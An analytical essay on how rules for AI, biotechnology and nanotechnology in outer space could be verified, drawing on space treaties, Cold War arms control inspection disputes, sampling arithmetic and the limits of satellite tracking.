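# Verifying Rules on Artificial Intelligence, Biotechnology and Nanotechnology in Outer Space

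## What verification means and which rules exist in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the founding agreement of space law. Its members promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, but the treaty provides no means of checking that they comply. VeSPoTec (2025), a German research group on nuclear verification, points out that the treaty does not specify how a state could show compliance or what evidence would count. Officials and specialists met in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss the problem, and one of them called the agreement "an arms control treaty without a verification regime", according to *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

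In 2024 US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Moscow denied it, and no international body can inspect to find out. The Washington Examiner (2026) reported that Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, repeated in April 2026 that Russia was considering placing such a weapon in low Earth orbit.

Engineers already use AI to steer spacecraft, and some propose moving data centres into orbit. Biologists hope to grow food and medicine there. If states wrote rules for AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology in space, someone would have to check for violations, and very few mechanisms exist for doing that.

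### Verification, monitoring and the judgement of compliance

Verification is an agreed process of collecting and assessing information to judge whether a party is keeping a rule. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the process into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the data, and judging whether they comply. Monitoring is only the collection of information. A state can monitor another without its consent or a treaty between them, as Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023) note in *Constant Vigilance?*, a longer UNIDIR study.

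The Russian military satellite Kosmos-2553 shows how monitoring and analysis can take place without verification. Russia launched it in 2022 into an orbit with so much radiation that most communications satellites avoid it, and observers later saw it tumbling and moving erratically, according to *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026), in Live Science. These observations are monitoring. Russia said the satellite was testing how electronics stand up to radiation. US officials answered that the radiation at that altitude was too weak for such a test, which is analysis. Press reports have linked the satellite to the alleged nuclear programme. The two governments had never agreed which measurements would settle the question, who would assess them or what Russia would have to show, so there was no verification and each kept its own conclusion.

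Better data alone would not have ended the argument, because the judgement depends on what the rule means. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues call it a political judgement, and think this matters most for technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Verification and violation under the Outer Space Treaty*, in The Space Review, recounts how two incidents in 1967, the treaty's first year, forced the Johnson administration to decide what would count as a violation. The answer depended on the meaning of "placing" a weapon in orbit or "stationing" it in space. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, reports that the US says Russia is developing its weapon "in violation of the Outer Space Treaty". But the ban covers placing, installing or stationing such a weapon, and a state that only builds one on the ground has not yet done any of these.

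The phrase "satellite verification" usually means watching the Earth from space, including missile silos, bases and factories. In the ABM, INF and New START treaties, which limited American and Soviet or Russian missiles and missile defences, the parties agreed to rely on "national technical means", a state's own satellites and sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Checking an object that is itself in space is a different task, and far fewer people have attempted it. Space situational awareness, the tracking of objects in orbit, can establish where a satellite is and how it moves but, as GCSP notes, not what is inside it. The closest historical link between the two tasks is the American Vela satellites. The United States put twelve of them more than 100,000 kilometres up to watch for nuclear explosions that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade, in space as well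 as in the air. They could detect an explosion, but not an unexploded bomb inside a satellite.

### What states owe one another under the treaty

The ban is in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* reprints. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, states may act only for peaceful purposes and may not build military bases or test weapons of any type. In orbit around the Earth, the treaty prohibits only nuclear weapons and "other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", a phrase it does not define. The ban therefore does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, or a nuclear missile that crosses space on its way to a target. When the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed in September 2026 that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", he did not say what kind they were. Article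 IV does not restrict them unless they are weapons of mass destruction.

Article VI makes states internationally responsible for what their nationals do in space, and private activities "require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This is probably the most useful provision in the treaty for a verification agency, since there is always a government to ask, and that government ought to know what it has licensed. However, the text does not describe what supervision consists of or require states to share its results. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues list a thorough national licensing process among the possible signs that a state is complying, and opaque dealings between governments and private operators among the possible signs that it is not, but they add that such indicators are not conclusive.

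Article IX of the treaty requires a state to consult other states before any activity that it expects to cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities. A state that fears interference from another state's activity may also request consultation. UNIDIR sees some value in the resulting exchange of information. But consultation depends on interference, not on whether a rule was broken. If a company altered a dangerous microbe in a sealed laboratory module, it would not interfere with anyone, and other states would have little basis for requesting consultation unless they could argue that the work threatened their own activities. Article IX also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, which is the legal basis for planetary protection, the practice of keeping spacecraft biologically clean.

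Under Article X, states must consider "on a basis of equality" requests from other states to observe the flight of the space objects they launch. They need not agree to these requests, and the two governments settle the conditions between themselves. UNIDIR suggests that an observing state could compare its own tracking data with the launching state's, and that a state without tracking equipment could observe flights it otherwise could not. Even if the launching state agrees, observers would see a rocket in flight with the payload (the equipment the spacecraft carries to do its job) enclosed inside. Article XII of the treaty gives states a right to visit installations and vehicles on celestial bodies, but not in Earth orbit, where the nuclear ban matters most. American and Soviet negotiators were both wary of inspection and accepted this omission.

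### What a state must declare

The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, adds a duty to declare. For each object on its registry a state must send the UN Secretary-General, "as soon as practicable", the following:

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- basic orbital parameters, meaning the time the object takes to go round, the tilt of its orbit against the equator, and its highest and lowest points;
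- the object's general function.

Most of this information describes where an object came from and where it is, which a state with good radars can often work out. Only the last item concerns what the object does, and a state can meet it with a few words. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) calls the registration requirements "relatively inconcrete". A government could register a weather satellite, an orbiting data centre and a sealed biology laboratory with nearly identical entries, because it need not declare the payload, the computing power, the software or any living thing on board.

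The convention has one provision that looks more like verification. If a state cannot identify an object that has caused damage or may be hazardous, other states with tracking facilities must help identify it on request "to the greatest extent feasible", under arrangements the parties still have to agree. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended fuller entries, including changes in a satellite's operating status and its move to a disposal orbit. These additions improve the record of an object's life but reveal nothing more about its contents. UNIDIR also warns that outsiders may find it hard to check what a state has submitted, and that gaps can be innocent or deliberate.

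### What a standard could be

People who call for "standards" on a technology in space may have very different rules in mind, and a verifier's job depends on the rule. The rules in the third column below are invented examples that no state has adopted.

| Kind of rule | Existing example | Invented example | What a verifier must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | No self-copying nanomachines outside a sealed container | Whether even one forbidden object exists |
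| Quantitative limit | 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side under New START (2010–2026) | A ceiling on the AI computing power of one satellite | The true number, including anything left out of the count |
| Safety procedure | UN guidelines on reducing space debris | Sterilising a biology module before it returns to Earth | Whether the operator carried out the steps |
| Duty to declare | The Registration Convention | Naming engineered organisms before launch | Whether the declaration is true and complete |

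These kinds of verification can also be combined. Under New START, the two sides declared their missiles and then inspected each other's bases to check the declarations. Bans on technologies with many peaceful uses are harder to verify. UNIDIR's comparison of treaties shows that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons define what is banned by its intended use. The same microbe may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in a weapons programme, so an inspector who finds it must still determine what it is for.

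Gleason (2024) explains that "verification of compliance" is a term of art that implicitly refers to legally binding treaties. Outsiders can monitor a company and judge whether it follows voluntary guidelines, but a company that departs from them has not breached a legal obligation.

### Which standards exist

Very few rules exist in space. The UN collection of space law contains five treaties, separate sets of principles on satellite television, remote sensing and nuclear power sources, and later guidelines on debris and nuclear safety. None was written for AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology. However, states have agreed on rules for a particular technology in space when they wanted them, as they did for nuclear power sources.

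Of the three technologies, biotechnology has the most law, nearly all of it about weapons or contamination. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and the term is usually understood to include biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. But like the Outer Space Treaty, the convention has a gap in verification. UNIDIR's comparison lists no mandatory declarations and no international monitoring process, only consultation and the option of asking the Security Council to investigate.

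The closest thing to a rule on AI in space is a framework that NASA, the US space agency, published in 2021. Its six principles for responsible use include that a system should be explainable, secure and accountable. The framework binds no other country and concentrates on civilian missions. Nanotechnology has even less. *The Future Regulation of Space Technologies* (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2024), a review for the British government, covers AI, engineering biology and "novel materials and nanotechnology" under separate headings, which begins to sort the subject but falls well short of a rule.

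The diplomacy of 2025 did not change this. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, describes a UN working group on preventing an arms race in space that spent its first session, in April, on procedure and adopted an agenda only in July. The group deals with weapons, and states have disagreed for decades about which weapons to prohibit and how to verify a prohibition. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, which was still in the legislative process at the end of the year. Raju describes its measures on debris, collision avoidance, cybersecurity, satellite brightness and environmental damage. Even these drew a US complaint of "unacceptable regulatory burdens". The specialists in Geneva in May 2026 widely regarded reopening the Outer Space Treaty as politically unrealistic. Some pointed out that states had yet to carry out transparency measures they had already recommended,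 even by consensus.

### Who has argued for standards

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the most sweeping case for restraint. According to Crawford's (2022) review, he approves of using space to protect the Earth, which includes monitoring arms control agreements from orbit. But he considers settling other worlds as dangerous as military expansion into space, or more so in the long run, because colonies could fight over resources, turn asteroids into weapons and evolve into people with little in common with those on Earth. He also argues that a world government facing armed neighbours in space would come under pressure to become tyrannical. He proposes "relinquishment", which means giving up an activity completely, in this case for at least several centuries.

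The three technologies enter this debate as dangers that space expansion would make worse. Bayesian Investor (2023), a critical reviewer, notes that much of what Deudney objects to is nanotechnology, AI and genetic modification. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, reports the link most clearly: Earth could not stop a distant colony from developing hostile AI, because the colony would be outside its direct influence. Fenwick adds that Deudney spends little time on AI. A reviewer at Centauri Dreams (2020), a website on interstellar flight, objects that the technologies will arrive whether or not anyone settles space. This seems right, but it does not address the difficulty of enforcing rules at a distance. Inspectors who can enforce a rule in a laboratory on Earth may be unable to enforce it on Mars.

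Crawford replies that distance matters less than Deudney thinks, because messages can cross the whole Solar System faster today than they could cross the thirteen American states in 1787, so federal institutions might be able to cover it. Message time is a weak measure for verification, though, since an inspector has to arrive in person or by robot. Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone at home. Relinquishment is a ban, and somebody has to notice when a party breaks it. The reviews describe a table of activities to give up, along with support for stronger UN oversight, but they mention no procedure for inspecting anyone.

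Other writers want these technologies used in space, but under rules. The Carnegie Council, in a report on space biotechnology, argues for deeper international cooperation as genetics and spaceflight advance together. *OuterSpace and AI*, a GCSP essay, makes a similar plea about the convergence of AI with synthetic biology. The most specific proposal, on AI, comes from Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023) in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*. They worry that a small error in an autonomous system could kill a crew, and that rivalry between great powers will push AI into military satellites too early. They want NASA's framework to grow into an international standard that covers both military and civilian uses.

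Several of their ideas would help an inspector. Operators would keep accessible logs of data and decisions, and a new system would go through a structured approval process before its first use. A "living registry" would catalogue adequate AI capabilities, with regular independent audits. Where a failure could kill, people would always keep a medium to high level of control. But Richards and colleagues do not say who would audit a military satellite or what access the auditor would have. They also propose no way to check that a spacecraft in orbit is still running the software the auditor approved.

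## Adequate verification: how much certainty is enough

Any agency that checked spacecraft would sometimes miss a violation, so states would have to decide in advance how much doubt they could accept. Nuclear negotiators have argued about the same question since the 1950s.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the best-known answer during the INF talks of the 1980s. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". James Baker, a later secretary of state, added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, a commentary on a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material, calls the two criteria together the nearest thing to an official test.

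Verification is adequate if it meets Nitze's test. American officials in the 1970s already used the word "adequate" for much the same idea, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress. Reagan's officials thought that standard too lenient, because a state that broke small provisions at will could gain politically even if it gained nothing militarily. They preferred "effective" verification. But the two standards turned out much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

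Nitze told senators in 1988 that the INF measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and he credited the treaty's clear wording as well as the inspections.

### What counts as significant, and what detection is for

How large a violation must be before it matters depends on how many weapons already exist. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, testified in 1988 that even a hundred secretly deployed Soviet SS-20 missiles would have little military effect, though the political effects would be far-reaching (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Responding to the INF Treaty Violation*, 2017). By that reasoning, almost no breach of the INF Treaty would have met Nitze's threshold. Ford judged in 2009 that thirty extra Chinese weapons would not upend the strategic balance, since China already had 200 to 300, but that in a world without nuclear weapons the first one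 would matter immediately.

The Outer Space Treaty permits no nuclear warheads in orbit, so even one is a significant violation. The physical effects support this, since a single detonation would promptly affect about a fifth of the low Earth orbit band, according to a study cited in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026).

Adequate verification requires more than the ability to detect a violation. The Vela satellites suited a ban on nuclear testing, but they would have given no warning of a bomb hidden in orbit. Adequacy also depends on whether a state can and will respond to cheating. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the 1970s and 1980s many American analysts expected the United States to lack the weapons or the political will to answer Soviet violations. They opposed the arms control treaties however closely the United States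 could monitor Soviet compliance.

Another aim of verification is to deter violations. A government may obey a rule because it fears exposure, even if inspectors would probably miss the violation. Hiding a weapon also costs money and can leave its owner less sure that it works. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that verification deters significant secret violations but not minor stretching of limits or self-serving readings of ambiguous clauses. Governments sometimes see no need for deterrence, as when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended the absence of verification measures in the 2002 Moscow Treaty on the ground that neither side had an interest in evading it.

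### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests shows how governments decide how much doubt to accept. Analysts using seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some suspicious sites. The Soviet Union regarded more than a few visits as spying.

According to a TIME chronology, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in 1960, while the United States suggested 20, and withdrew the offer in 1961. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a later misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In December 1962 the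 Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting an "offer" that the Americans denied having made.

More technical information did not resolve the disagreement. The two sides met privately ten times in January 1963. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that the Soviet envoys handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and that both sides supplied measurements of background noise at proposed monitoring sites. Moscow ended the talks on 31 January.

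By February the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* contains notes of a White House meeting on 18 February. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year, and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would give a high enough probability to rule out a significant test. When Kennedy asked how big a test the Soviet Union could run, the answers ranged from 10 or 20 kilotons to 30. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, disagreed with the whole approach, believing that Soviet planners could spread a useful series of tests over several locations without being caught.

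In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August, still allowed underground testing. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parties verified compliance only by national technical means.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on lessons for AI agreements, argues that both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the findings of seismologists. The February notes mostly support this. McNamara reasoned from a count of events, but his acceptable range was six to ten, and there was no seismological reason to choose seven in particular.

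The political scientist Nancy Gallagher makes this argument most fully in a history of test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification that dominated US policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Governments need coalitions at home as well as a deal abroad, and the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate. Daley draws on her work to explain the dispute over "decoupling", the muffling of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could easily find the right geology, dig the cavity and hide the work, while supporters stressed how hard this would be. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone could not decide whose standard to adopt.

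Daley accepts that technical facts limit politicians' choices, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources, and scientists can measure false alarm rates. A Kennedy-era memorandum in the Hoover Institution's collections reports that new findings from Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear tests, gave some hope of modifying the US position. The number of inspections the Americans demanded did fall from 20 to seven in under three years, though bargaining may explain part of that. Seismologists put the number of ambiguous events at roughly 60, but how many of them to visit was a political decision.

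### The arithmetic of sampling

Inspectors rarely examine everything, but a formula gives the chance that a sample will reveal a violation. Suppose D of N objects break the rule. Inspectors examine a random share f of the objects and recognise each violating object they examine with probability k.

Take one violating object. It is in the sample with probability f and, if so, the inspectors recognise it with probability k, so the chance that they catch it is kf. The chance that it escapes is 1 − kf. If D objects escape more or less independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − kf)^D, and therefore

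P(at least one caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − kf)^D.

The approximation works when the sample is a small share of the whole. Only the product of k and f matters, so a mediocre instrument used on many objects can do as well as an excellent one used on few.

Huber applies this to a calculation about 7,852 Starlink satellites, the internet constellation run by SpaceX, in which inspector spacecraft would look for hidden warheads. With f = 0.1, k = 0.9 and D = 5, each warhead has a 0.91 chance of escaping. All five escape with probability 0.91^5, or 0.624, which leaves just over a 37 per cent chance of discovery. The exact figures, which allow for the fact that inspectors never draw the same satellite twice, are these:

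| Share inspected | 1 warhead | 5 warheads | 10 warheads | 20 warheads | 50 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.3% | 10.7% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 20.6% | 36.9% | 60.3% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 37.6% | 61.1% | 84.9% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 86.3% | 98.1% | over 99.9% |

Huber suggests that a 37 per cent risk of discovery may be enough to deter. A government that hid five warheads would face a more than one-in-three chance of public exposure, and might well decide against it. Its decision would depend on how damaging exposure would be, which the formula leaves out.

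The other side learns much less from a clean result. Huber calculates that if the inspectors find nothing, there is only a 43 per cent probability that five or fewer warheads are in orbit. This assumes that every possible number of warheads was equally likely beforehand, which is a very suspicious starting point. A less suspicious observer might think the rival equally likely to have hidden five warheads or none. A clean search of a tenth of the satellites should lower that observer's probability of five warheads from 50 to about 38 per cent.

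For a single warhead, the case that matters most under the Outer Space Treaty, inspecting a tenth of the constellation gives a 9 per cent chance of detection, which provides weak deterrence and almost no assurance. Inspecting all 7,852 satellites raises the chance to 90 per cent, but Huber's plan would need 69 inspector spacecraft and five years, and would reach half of the satellites only on day 673. The formula does not account for time, and a 90 per cent chance of detection within five years may fail Nitze's test if the owner could use the weapon in the first year.

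The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how likely quotas of three and seven inspections were to catch a secret test in 1963. Suppose that five of the year's 60 suspicious events were secret tests, that inspectors picked events at random, and that they always recognised a test site. Three visits would then have caught at least one test about 23 per cent of the time, and seven about 47 per cent. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first, which raises both figures. But they might also have failed to find the right spot, a problem General Maxwell Taylor listed among his doubts at the February meeting, and that would lower both figures.

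### False alarms

Inspectors can also make false accusations. In Huber's design, the instrument raises a false alarm on one harmless satellite in a thousand, or about eight across the whole constellation. If the constellation also contained one real warhead, the instrument would probably flag it too, but about nine in ten flagged satellites would still be harmless. If an agency published its first results, most of its accusations would be wrong.

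To rule out false alarms, Huber proposes sending an inspector back to within about half a kilometre to search for a different signal that harmless material does not produce. The sampling formula relies on this step because it assumes that no false alarms remain. An agency could instead require a stronger signal before raising an alarm. By Huber's statistical test, cutting false alarms to one in ten thousand while still catching nine warheads in ten would take about 30 per cent more exposure to the inspector's beam at the same distance.

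The 60 suspicious events of 1963 posed a similar problem. Seismometers flagged them, and the two governments bargained over how many on-site inspections to allow for a closer look. Eight suspects in five years is fewer than two a year, which even Khrushchev's quota of three would normally have covered. A better sensor can therefore prevent a political dispute, whereas one that raised false alarms ten times as often would produce about 16 suspects a year and bring back the dispute over quotas.

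All of this assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of objects to choose from. Sampling cannot find a violation that is not on the list, whatever the values of f and k. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that international nuclear inspections originally concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections.

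### Rules with nothing obvious to count

Warheads can be counted individually, but nuclear material cannot, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. For plutonium it is eight kilograms. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within a set time, about a month for plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon. Baker explains that nuclear material makes a good unit because getting hold of it is the hardest step in building a bomb, it is rare, and it emits radiation. An equivalent for AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology would need some of the same properties.

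The natural unit for a limit on computing is the number of operations a training run uses, but the number that matters keeps changing. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, so a run below the limit may produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation while answering questions, without a new training run. States would also have to decide how to add up a run that several firms or countries share, because ten satellites could each do a tenth of the work and stay under a limit written for one satellite.

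Fast detection would matter more for AI training than for plutonium. If the limit were, hypothetically, 10^25 operations, a cluster performing 10^19 a second would reach it in a million seconds, or under 12 days. A yearly inspection would almost certainly come too late, and shutting down the cluster does not undo the violation once the operator has copied the finished model elsewhere. Daley concludes that an agreement would need continuous records or checks during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspect.

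For an inert nanomaterial, such as a coating or a powder, a rule could set limits by mass if the harm grows with the amount. It might limit how many grams of a toxic powder a crewed station carries. Counting particles would be pointless, since a visible speck can contain billions. Detection could take weeks if the danger came from slow exposure, but it would have to happen before launch if the worry was a sudden release into the cabin air. The term "nanomaterial" refers only to size, so it is not enough to determine which rule applies.

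No weight threshold works for a microbe that can copy itself. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours if nothing limits its growth, so the significant quantity is one living cell. The same would be true of a self-copying nanomachine, if anyone built one. Inspectors could instead count sealed containers or laboratory modules and inspect a sample of them, but k would then be the chance of finding a few cells or machines somewhere inside a module. That chance could be very low early on, when detection would be most useful.

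The deadline for detection in both cases is the moment the material leaves containment, for instance when a crew opens a module or a capsule returns to Earth. Deterrence helps less here because many breaches would be accidental. A crew does not weigh the risk of discovery when a culture leaks through a faulty seal, so an agency would have to find the leak before anyone opened the hatch.

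## Remoteness: what can be learned by tracking objects and visiting bases

Inspectors who want to examine a sample of satellites need a complete list to draw from. Radars and telescopes provide that list and most of what a government can learn about another country's satellites without that country's help. They show where an object is, how it moves and sometimes what it looks like from outside, but the measurements get worse with distance.

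### How sensors follow an object

A radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, the change in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar, and the direction of the antenna gives the position in the sky. Analysts use several such readings to calculate an orbit and predict where the object will be next. If it turns up somewhere else, it has probably manoeuvred or hit something. Radar works in daylight and through cloud, but the power it needs rises with the fourth power of the distance. Satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Detecting an object there takes about 1.7 million times as much power as detecting the same object at 1,000 kilometres.

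Telescopes suit the higher orbits better because they use reflected sunlight, though ground-based ones need darkness and a clear sky. Brightness gives a rough idea of an object's size, and regular flickering suggests that it is tumbling. Radio receivers can detect a satellite only when it transmits. Its signals show that it is working and which frequencies it uses.

Laser ranging times a pulse of light, whereas radar times a radio pulse. In one set of trials, receivers at three sites tracked uncooperative objects 60 per cent of the time and located them about ten times as precisely as radar, according to *SSA for Verification*, a feasibility study published by the Netherlands Space Office in August 2025. Laser ranging could also raise suspicions that an agency wants to calm, because a 40-watt laser, about what ranging debris requires, can permanently damage a satellite's camera, and the owner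 might take the measurement for an attack.

Sensors in orbit avoid the weather, and infrared cameras there can detect the heat of an engine firing. The company HEO Robotics photographs other spacecraft from its satellites (Silverstein 2023, *Verifying Compliance*, Secure World Foundation). A good picture can show solar panels, antennas or a robotic arm, but not what is inside the spacecraft. Finding a warhead inside would take a radiation instrument of the kind Huber proposes.

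### How small an object they can see

Tracking networks can follow objects as small as several centimetres across in low Earth orbit, but they reliably detect only larger pieces in geostationary orbit. Fragments a millimetre wide can still make a satellite fail, and Silverstein notes that no current system tracks them reliably.

The United States, Britain and Australia are building a radar network, the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC), to track objects in geostationary orbit. Edwards (2026) reports in *Space Force Deploys DARC Early for Space Domain Awareness* that the US Space Force approved it for early use in September 2025, before full acceptance. By July 2026 the official date for turning on the Australian site had slipped to at least 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Congressional Marks So Far Contain Full Funding For DARC, Despite Program Struggles*, although operators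 were already using the site.

The Moon is more than ten times as far away as geostationary orbit, so a radar on Earth would need about 13,000 times as much power to detect the same object there. *CisLunarSense* (2026), a design calculation, places a radio sensor on the Lunar Gateway, a proposed station in orbit around the Moon. The sensor would detect a one-metre object only within 97 kilometres, less than 3 per cent of the Moon's width. With the noise and interference of a ground station, the calculated range falls to 12 kilometres, and the paper dismisses ground-based tracking of the region as unfeasible.

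*Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects* (2026) deals with finding faint objects in cislunar space from Earth by adding many images together along a suspected path. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026), which studies where to put observer satellites, assumes that they can see objects about 4,000 times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. But an object between the observer and the Sun shows its dark side, and may be too faint to detect however large it is. A state can calculate when this will happen, and could time a manoeuvre to coincide with it.

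### Rules on behaviour and rules on objects

Tracking can check many behaviour rules, such as restrictions on breaking up another satellite or approaching one uninvited, because they concern position and movement. It can rarely check object rules, which restrict what a thing is or contains.

American and Soviet negotiators ran into this difference in 1978 and 1979, when they discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons. Gleason recounts that the Soviet side wanted to count the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, as a weapon because it could manoeuvre, had a robotic arm and could carry other objects back to Earth. The Americans refused and wanted limits only on dedicated weapons that observers could tell apart from other satellites. Another suggestion was to forbid satellites from touching another country's satellite or changing its orbit, which would have avoided having to decide whether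 the Shuttle was a weapon.

Gleason is fairly optimistic that states can identify weapons too. He points out that in July 2020 US officials publicly called a Russian satellite an orbital weapon, which implies some ability to tell weapons from other satellites. However, one of those officials based the charge on behaviour, citing tests in which he said Russia had fired projectiles in orbit. The charge would have been much harder to make about a satellite that had never fired anything.

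In a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, the Netherlands Space Office reviewed the available sensors, compared three tracking networks, and assessed which of ten hostile or irresponsible acts tracking could detect.

| Act | Can tracking detect it? |
|---|---|
| Gripping or ramming another satellite | Yes |
| Approaching or touching a satellite without its owner's permission | Yes |
| Damaging a satellite with chemical sprays or high-power radiation | Only by showing that the suspect was close |
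| Scattering long-lived debris | Depends on the size of the pieces |
| Striking a satellite from the ground | No, it happens too fast |
| Dazzling a satellite's sensors with a laser | No |
| Jamming or hacking a satellite's commands | No |
| Jamming or faking a satellite's signals | No |
| Disabling ground stations | No |
| Attacking targets on the ground, in the air or in space from orbit | No |

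Some of the study's judgments that an act cannot be detected are stricter than its own discussion supports. It describes how radio receivers can help trace jamming and how trackers can follow the debris left by a strike from the ground. But the general pattern holds, because most of the acts it judges undetectable leave the satellite's path unchanged. Tracking also cannot establish intent, according to the study.

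Silverstein began by surveying arms control, humanitarian and environmental agreements and interviewing officials and specialists. He found five recurring verification practices: national reports, inspections by other parties, inspections by an organisation, national technical means, and technical means under international control. Using unclassified information, he then compared what three possible space agreements would require with what countries' sensors could do. He concluded that no state or group of states was well placed to verify any of the agreements comprehensively.

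### An anti-satellite test, a follower and a repair satellite

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground. To verify a ban on such tests, an observer has to detect the break-up and connect it to a missile and its owner. Trackers can see the debris, but detecting the launch is harder because only the United States has a global system for doing so. Russia's ground radars reach about 6,000 kilometres, and the low-frequency sound sensors used to detect nuclear tests have also picked up rocket launches. Observers can often infer who launched the missile from the target, since states test on their own satellites, but a state could hide its role by aiming at old debris that nobody can trace.

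A ban on destructive tests is therefore fairly checkable, but the evidence comes late by Nitze's standard. By the time trackers have counted the fragments, the state that fired already knows that its missile works. Detection is useful mostly for the political damage it does to that state. A state could also deliberately fly a missile past its target, which would leave no debris and would not break the ban.

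A satellite that follows another causes no countable damage. Speakers at a UN conference in September 2025 mentioned such "shadowing" in geostationary orbit (Mai and Mathe, 2025, *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report*). The Dutch study finds that networks can determine with reasonable accuracy whether two objects came within a few hundred metres of each other. A rule would have to specify a distance, so the margin of error would matter. In a hypothetical case, if a rule forbade uninvited approaches closer than one kilometre and trackers knew each satellite's position to within 500 metres, a measured gap of 800 metres would not prove a violation, because the true gap could be as large as 1.8 kilometres.

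Margins of error are also one reason analysts disagree. Silverstein points out that many of them calculate collision risk with undisclosed methods, and that nobody can reconcile two results without knowing the assumptions behind them. He would leave this problem to a technical forum rather than to treaty negotiators.

A repair satellite with a robotic arm might refuel a failing satellite or tear the antenna off a healthy one. A photograph of the arm does not show its purpose, so a ban on "weapons" would revive the argument about the Shuttle. A rule against touching a satellite without its owner's consent is easier to check. Silverstein suggests states could also announce repair missions in advance, which would leave fewer unexplained approaches to investigate. He warns that the parties would have to define "destroyed", since some legitimate repairs create debris.

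Timing is the weak point of this solution. If an unannounced satellite approaches over several days, the target's owner can protest or move the target out of the way, but a satellite that has already spent months nearby on a legitimate job repairing another satellite may need only hours for its final approach. Analysts can reduce the surprise by considering more than the hardware, and Gleason cites a proposal to examine how a state developed a technology, how it deploys it and how fast it could convert it to military use. This requires intelligence that a tracking network does not collect.

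Most rules on AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology would apply to objects rather than behaviour, and software, a bacterial culture or a coating cannot be detected from an object's orbit. Trackers could still help verify a few rules on behaviour, such as a requirement that a capsule carrying living material land at an agreed site, because tracking networks already predict re-entries. They could not detect a release of nanoparticles, which are at least several hundred thousand times smaller than the smallest objects they follow.

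### Who owns the sensors

The United States runs the largest tracking network and keeps the most complete catalogue. Russia's sites are mostly in Asia, while China uses ground radars and a small fleet of tracking ships. Silverstein found that most sensors are in the northern hemisphere and that no organisation covers all Earth orbits.

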